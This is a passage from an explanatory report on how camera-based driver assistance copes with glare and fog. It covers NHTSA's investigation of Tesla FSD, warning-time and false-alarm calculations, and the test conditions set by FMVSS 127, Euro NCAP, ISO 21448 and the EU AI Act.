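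Exposure compensation can reduce saturation but not scattering. If the camera in the example cuts its exposure to a tenth, it records 540 electrons for the pedestrian and 600 for the wall, including those released by scattered light. Scattered light still accounts for about 90% of each count, and the difference of 60 electrons is now only 1.8 times the random variation. Some glare will therefore still meet NHTSA's definition however well the camera adjusts.

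According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, it could help, because the difference of 600 electrons would reach the network without first shrinking from 31 grey values to 9. But raw counts can't restore detail in a full pixel or remove the noise that comes with scattered light, so the claim that the capability eliminates the degradation would need strong evidence. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, for the cars and software versions that have the feature, and for an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

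### How much time a warning leaves

In the July request, NHTSA also asks Tesla for measurements of how far FSD can see and how quickly it reacts when it can't. For clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the agency wants the greatest distance at which the system detects that an object is present and the greatest distance at which it classifies what the object is. It also asks Tesla to describe conditions that vary in strength in physical terms, such as visibility range or fog density.

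For conditions in which FSD hands control back, the agency asks for four intervals:

- from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

A simple calculation shows why fractions of a second matter. Suppose a stopped vehicle becomes visible at a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, the driver takes *r* seconds to start braking after an alert, and the brakes slow the car by *a* metres per second every second. The time the system can use before it alerts the driver is

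*d*/*v* − *r* − *v*/(2*a*).

In the next table, *d* is set to 100 metres and *a* to 7, which represents hard braking on a dry road. The table compares an attentive driver, who reacts in 1.5 seconds, with a less attentive one, who takes 2.5 seconds.

| Speed | Time available, attentive driver | Time available, less attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| 72 km/h | 2.1 s | 1.1 s |
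| 90 km/h | 0.7 s | none (0.3 s too late) |
| 108 km/h | none (0.3 s too late) | none (1.3 s too late) |

At 90 km/h, the system has 0.7 seconds to recognise the problem and alert an attentive driver. If it takes half a second longer, the car travels another 12.5 metres before braking and hits the stopped vehicle at about 48 km/h. At 108 km/h, even an instant alert comes too late, so the car can avoid a collision only by slowing down before the stopped vehicle comes into view. An alert one second before impact, which would fit NHTSA's phrase "immediately before the crash", leaves even an attentive driver no time to brake.

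Degradation detection can provide that earlier warning because it doesn't have to find the obstacle. Suppose the fog begins 200 metres before the stopped vehicle. At 90 km/h, an alert one second after the car enters the fog leaves 175 metres, and an attentive driver needs about 82 metres to react and stop. The driver would have to slow down before seeing a reason to, so the warning must be one that people notice and believe. Sun glare after a bend may not allow such an early warning.

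In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know what studies supported this. A driver who is looking elsewhere takes longer to notice a silent message. In the table, this delay corresponds to a move from the middle column towards the last one.

### The cost of false alarms

A carmaker could warn drivers earlier by making degradation detection more sensitive, but this would also cause more false alerts. Suppose cameras are degraded in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the clear ones gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. A stricter detector that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.2% gives 80 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Drivers are more likely to trust the stricter detector, but it misses 20 degraded minutes instead of 5.

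Minutes of degraded visibility are rare, so accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for melanomas. NHTSA instead asks Tesla for separate counts of correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases, and cases where the detector correctly gave no alert. It wants these counts for two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, and whether changes that reduced needless braking made the system miss more degraded views.

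### Whether confidence falls as images get worse

Degradation detection can use a separate detector or the vision software's own confidence. Using confidence works only if it falls when accuracy does. When a well-calibrated model has 80% confidence, for example, it is right about 80% of the time.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested image classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using distortions like those in ImageNet-C at increasing strengths. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, so confidence scores became less reliable as errors became more common. Adjusting the scores using clean images gave good calibration on clean images but not on strongly distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, although it also became less reliable under strong distortion.

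In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that recent networks, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less when images differed from the training data. But both studies concern classifiers that give a whole image one label, and a car's vision system must identify which parts of its view have become unreliable. The confidence of the segmentation network that Sakaridis and colleagues tested did not help identify such areas in real bad weather, and Erol's compressed vision-language model assigned almost full confidence to its answers even when they were wrong.

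A drop in average confidence would not be enough for a car, because it may be too small to trigger an alarm. If fog lowers confidence from 95% to 85% while accuracy falls to 50%, an alarm set to go off below 70% will not sound. A hidden pedestrian is a harder problem, because a detector that misses the pedestrian draws no box and so gives no confidence score. NHTSA asks which reduced visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise, and Tesla can answer only by testing in conditions chosen independently of its own alerts.

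### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. On this view, a driver who meets fog is responsible for taking over. But a driver can only intervene in time if they notice the danger themselves or the car alerts them early enough. Drivers will often see fog before any alert appears, but they can't see how well the cameras are working in it.

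NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla's statements lead drivers to expect too much. In its July request, the agency quotes posts claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and, in Musk's words, "can operate in all conditions". It asks whether each claim matches how FSD performs in testing and whether the claim implies more capability than FSD has.

Tesla's technical defence is largely secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response permanently confidential, arguing that rivals could use them to improve their own cars. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis behind the "three of nine" figure.

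Tesla's answers to the 24 July questions were due by August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. Answers to the questions on distances and warning times were still due in August. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal filings to report further deaths and raised the problem of redacted records. Those three crashes can't simply be added to the nine, because this investigation doesn't cover Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

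### What nine crashes cannot show

Nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from the nine known crashes. The rate would be one known crash per 1.1 million kilometres if the distance was 10 million kilometres, but one per 11 million if it was 100 million. Dividing by the 3.2 million vehicles would not solve this, since some owners use FSD daily and others have tried it once.

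A crash rate would also need a baseline, because people crash in fog too. The relevant comparison is with similar cars on similar roads in the same visibility, driven without FSD or with a system that has radar. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which will help, but not for mileage by weather. Drivers may also switch FSD off when fog gets thick, so the foggy kilometres driven with FSD could be easier than those driven without it.

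The conditions in the nine crashes are always the same, as Electrek remarks, because of how investigators selected them. The crashes therefore can't show what share of FSD's failures happen in poor visibility or support a general figure for Tesla's update. Even if the nine were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%.

The count also depends on definitions. In 2024, NHTSA included a crash if FSD had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, and in 2026 it shortened that window to 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver took over from FSD 20 seconds before impact would no longer be counted. Over the same period, the agency also widened the definition to include poor visibility that investigators identified only afterwards. In December 2025, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the agency asked for data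 on 22 reported incidents, some of which may have been unrelated to visibility.

The definition of reduced visibility also makes a success rate hard to calculate. It covers only conditions that keep the system from classifying objects or the path properly, so fog that FSD handles well doesn't count. To measure how often FSD handles fog well, an engineer would have to define fog by something measured outside the car, such as visibility in metres, and record every drive through it, including the uneventful ones.

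## Which conditions vehicle tests and EU law require

NHTSA, which is investigating Tesla's crashes in glare and fog, also writes the safety standards for new American cars. Its standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, excludes both conditions from its tests. Emergency braking systems detect an imminent collision and brake if the driver hasn't, or brake harder if the driver isn't braking enough. Carmakers may meet the standard with any sensors, including cameras alone.

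### The conditions in FMVSS 127

To pass, a car must warn the driver and stop or slow down without touching the target. The conditions below come from the US government's online text of the standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as it stood in August 2026.

| | Test condition |
|---|---|
| Daylight | at least 2,000 lux, about the light on a road on an overcast day |
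| Darkness | at most 0.2 lux, with lower beams and separately with upper beams |
| Weather | no rain or snow, 0 to 40 °C, light to moderate wind |
| Visibility | unaffected by fog, smoke, ash or other particles |
| Road | dry and even, with nothing overhead and no stray objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path |
| Sensors | free of dirt and obstructions |
| Targets | a dummy car, an adult mannequin and a child mannequin |

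Under the standard, as published in the eCFR, testers also may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and less than 25° horizontally from the car's centreline. A similar rule for the dark tests covers driving towards a low moon.

When the sun is that low, the exclusion covers 100° of the 360° of possible headings, or 28%. In Denver at the equinoxes, the sun is below 15° for about 1.3 hours after sunrise and again before sunset. In late December, each period lasts about 1.7 hours, out of just over nine hours of daylight. In Anchorage, the midwinter sun never rises above 6°, so a driver heading south at noon is outside the test conditions throughout December.

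Only one test includes occlusion. A child mannequin walks out from in front of two parked dummy cars at 5 km/h, in daylight, while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. The distances in the standard imply that, at 50 km/h, the child comes into view roughly 1.7 seconds before the collision, when the car is about 23 metres away. Hard braking takes about 14 metres, which leaves the system about 0.7 seconds to recognise the child and start braking. The test is demanding, but the standard has no night-time version.

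### Headlamps and speed

The tests in the dark show how much one condition can change the result. NHTSA tested six model year 2023 cars at night for *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which introduced the standard. The table gives the number of cars that met the requirement.

| Pedestrian | Upper beams | Lower beams |
|---|---|---|
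| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing in the road | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walking along the road | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Of these combinations of car and scenario, 83% would have passed a test that used only upper beams, and 44% would have passed one that used only lower beams. Most drivers use lower beams. In a survey the agency cites, only 18% of 3,200 vehicles with no others nearby had their upper beams on.

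As in VeriVis, a system has to pass across a whole range of settings. Most of the standard's speeds are ranges, such as "any" speed from 10 to 60 km/h. In US safety standards, "any" means that the agency can choose which value in the range to test, so a carmaker can't tune the system for a few known speeds. This is a sensible precaution, because two cars in NHTSA's earlier research did better at 48 km/h than at 40.

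### Why NHTSA wants repeatable tests

US law requires safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA later buys some and tests them. If a car fails, the agency must be able to show that the car was at fault, and the carmaker must have been able to find out beforehand that it would fail.

Natural fog makes that difficult. If visibility falls from 150 to 100 metres between two test runs, the share of light that reaches the camera from a pedestrian mannequin 50 metres away falls from 37% to 22%, according to the fog formula used for driving scenes. If the car stops in the first run and hits the mannequin in the second, the thicker fog may explain the different result.

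NHTSA excludes a low sun because it "can create sensor anomalies that may lead to unrepeatable test results". But a driver would want a test to find these anomalies. Glare is no less dangerous because tests of it are hard to repeat, and that difficulty is a good reason to measure the light carefully and do many runs.

Several companies and groups asked for harder conditions. Lidar suppliers wanted tests in direct sunlight, which could also have helped them sell sensors. Aptiv, a parts supplier, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked for tests in sun glare, rain, fog and smoke. NHTSA agreed that driving in direct sunlight is a safety problem, but said it lacked the data to judge the suppliers' claims and that gathering more would delay the rule. Other suppliers supported excluding poor visibility from the tests because they thought repeatable conditions would be hard to create.

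One company, Applied, proposed adding virtual tests, which would make fog and glare perfectly repeatable. NHTSA replied that it would first need to know that the simulated scenes represented the real world and that a real car would get the same result. It had no simulator validated for this purpose. The agency's caution was reasonable, because vision models can rank quite differently in synthetic fog than in real fog.

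### What a pass leaves untested

The exclusions limit what the standard requires as well as what NHTSA tests. The agency first proposed requiring emergency braking to work in all environments. After carmakers objected that they couldn't certify a system for unspecified conditions, it limited the requirement to the test conditions. A car whose emergency braking never works in fog could meet the standard.

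Most serious crashes happen in ordinary weather. According to NHTSA, 72% of fatal rear-end crashes occurred in clear conditions and 28% in other conditions. The figures don't count glare separately, so the 72% can include crashes in low sun, which usually happen under a clear sky.

Another gap is that the tests with a dummy car take place only in daylight, although about half of fatal rear-end crashes happen at other times. NHTSA argues that its own night tests gave much the same results, that a system able to find pedestrians at night can probably also find tail lamps, and that radar works equally well in any light. The last argument doesn't apply to a car without radar.

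The standard requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including any loss of performance "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to show the driver a warning light if it finds one. This wording clearly covers mud on the lens, but it doesn't seem to cover fog in front of a clean lens, and sun glare is a doubtful case. The parts supplier ZF suggested testing the warning by putting tape over a camera, but the 2024 rule left such details to later laboratory instructions.

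### A deadline that may move

Most new cars must comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate from September 1, 2029, and small manufacturers have another year. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, although the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's official publication.

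The agency says it proposed the delay because the technology has improved less than expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. The announcement mentions no tests in glare, rain or fog.

A lawsuit could still change the standard. The carmakers' main US association challenged it in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold that February while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

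### Euro NCAP adds glare and clutter

Euro NCAP, an organisation that rates new cars for buyers, went further in 2026. It can be more flexible than a regulator because a car with a poor rating may still go on sale. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes three levels of difficulty:

- The standard range contains each scenario in its simplest and most controlled form.
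- The extended range varies the speeds and the point of impact.
- The robustness layers change other features of the scene.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes changes in a target's speed or position, clutter, obstructed views and glare. In one speed variation, an adult mannequin crosses at 8 km/h instead of the usual 5. That changes the timing more than the image, so "robustness" has a broader meaning here than in ImageNet-C. Clutter, obstruction and glare are closer to natural distortions.

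The carmaker states how its car will perform, and a laboratory checks the claim under set conditions. Carmakers supply results for far more situations than a laboratory could test alone, but how far those results can be trusted depends on the laboratory's checks.

The new rating has four stages, each worth up to 100 points. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, and the robustness layers belong to this part. Glare therefore affects the rating, but a car can offset a poor result in glare with good results elsewhere. If glare were worth 2 points, for example, a car that failed it completely could still score 98 for crash avoidance. A driver who often faces the rising sun would need to see the glare result separately.

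Fog is harder to include in such a rating. When NHTSA wrote its rule, Euro NCAP's tests required visibility of at least 1 kilometre, which ruled out fog, because meteorologists use that term only when visibility is below 1 kilometre.

### Low sun under ISO 21448

A carmaker can't leave out a hazard just because it is hard to repeat. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, sets out how to deal with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera working as designed can fail to detect a pedestrian in glare. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

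Under ISO 21448, such a hazard arises from a design weakness and a triggering condition, which is a specific condition in a driving scene that makes the system react hazardously. The full definition also covers failure to prevent foreseeable misuse. Low sun is a triggering condition for a camera that saturates easily, but not for radar. The list of conditions to test therefore depends on the car's design as well as on where people drive it.

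For low sun and emergency braking, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The engineers describe what the system should do and its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, light and speeds in which it has to work.
2. They identify the hazards, here a failure to brake for a pedestrian or sudden braking for nothing, and judge how badly each could hurt someone.
3. They look for triggering conditions in sensor data, crash reports and hazard lists such as that of Zendel and colleagues. "Low sun" is too vague to test, so they specify the sun's height and direction, the dirt on the windscreen and whether the road is wet enough to reflect.
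4. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They could fit a better sensor, add radar, make the car slow down when its view is poor, or restrict when the function is available.
5. They test the known dangerous scenes on a track, on recorded drives or in simulation.
6. They search for unknown ones by driving widely and combining conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in white.
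7. They compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance, decide whether to release the system, and keep watching for new problems once customers have it.

The seventh step needs far more evidence than a track test provides. If a system misses nobody in *n* independent encounters, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, for large *n*. If the limit is one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters in low sun, the engineers therefore need around 30,000 encounters without a miss. Five successful runs on a track are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

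Under ISO 21448, the developer sets the limit and has to justify it. Two carmakers can follow the same process and end up with different limits, descriptions of low sun and numbers of test drives. The standard is voluntary, and FMVSS 127 doesn't require it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also does not specify which conditions to test. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for instance through backup systems. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

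The article does not list image distortions or set a severity level or pass mark. It mentions adversarial examples under cybersecurity, but not blur, fog or glare. A provider of X-ray software has to decide which faults matter for its images and justify that choice.

Article 15 reaches fewer vision systems than its wording suggests:

- Diagnostic imaging software is usually high-risk, because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.
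- Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd is high-risk where the law allows it at all. Software that only confirms that a traveller matches a passport is not on the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems, although masks can greatly raise its error rate.
- Cars are largely outside Article 15. The Act leaves them to EU vehicle law and asks the Commission to take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

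None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that will set out the Act's requirements in detail. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The work missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the part on accuracy and robustness was still a draft at the end of that year. Even a finished standard is unlikely to list distortions for every use, because it has to cover uses as different as face recognition and tumour detection.

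### A fixed list or one derived from use

FMVSS 127 and ImageNet-C use fixed public lists of test conditions, while ISO 21448 has each developer derive a list from the system's operating conditions. The main argument for a fixed list is that it makes results comparable, and Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the ImageNet-C list to prevent cherry-picking. NHTSA adds the legal argument that carmakers need to know in advance what the agency will test. It rejected a proposal to use a UN regulation's wording and test only when no wind is "liable to affect the results", because this doesn't tell carmakers how windy the test could be.

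A fixed list also makes it easier to tailor a system to the test. Developers can train on the listed distortions or similar ones, as Mintun and colleagues found, and a carmaker has little commercial reason to improve performance in fog if no published test includes it. Choosing test speeds at random from a public range makes it harder to prepare for particular speeds, but it doesn't test conditions missing from the list.

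Those who favour a derived list argue mainly that the test conditions should be relevant to actual use. Among vision researchers, they include Zendel and colleagues, who drew up a hazard list, and Shen, Zhao and their colleagues, who would fit the weights to the place of use. Aptiv and Consumer Reports made the same basic point to NHTSA when they asked for tests in the conditions drivers meet.

Deriving the list of test conditions from the system's operating conditions gives the developer more control over the result. A carmaker could define the operating conditions as "clear weather", leave out glare and fog, and truthfully report that the system passed every test on the list. Such exclusions are acceptable only if the car reliably detects when it has left its operating conditions and responds in time. The definition has to include measurable limits, such as visibility in metres, and someone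 other than the developer should check the limits and the detection.

The balance also depends on how well the developer knows where people will use the system. A camera on a harbour crane stays in one place, so its owner can measure how often fog occurs there and test for that. A carmaker sells the same model in Phoenix and Anchorage and can't control where owners drive it. Its derived list would therefore have to include almost everything on a good fixed list, along with the conditions that are hard to repeat.
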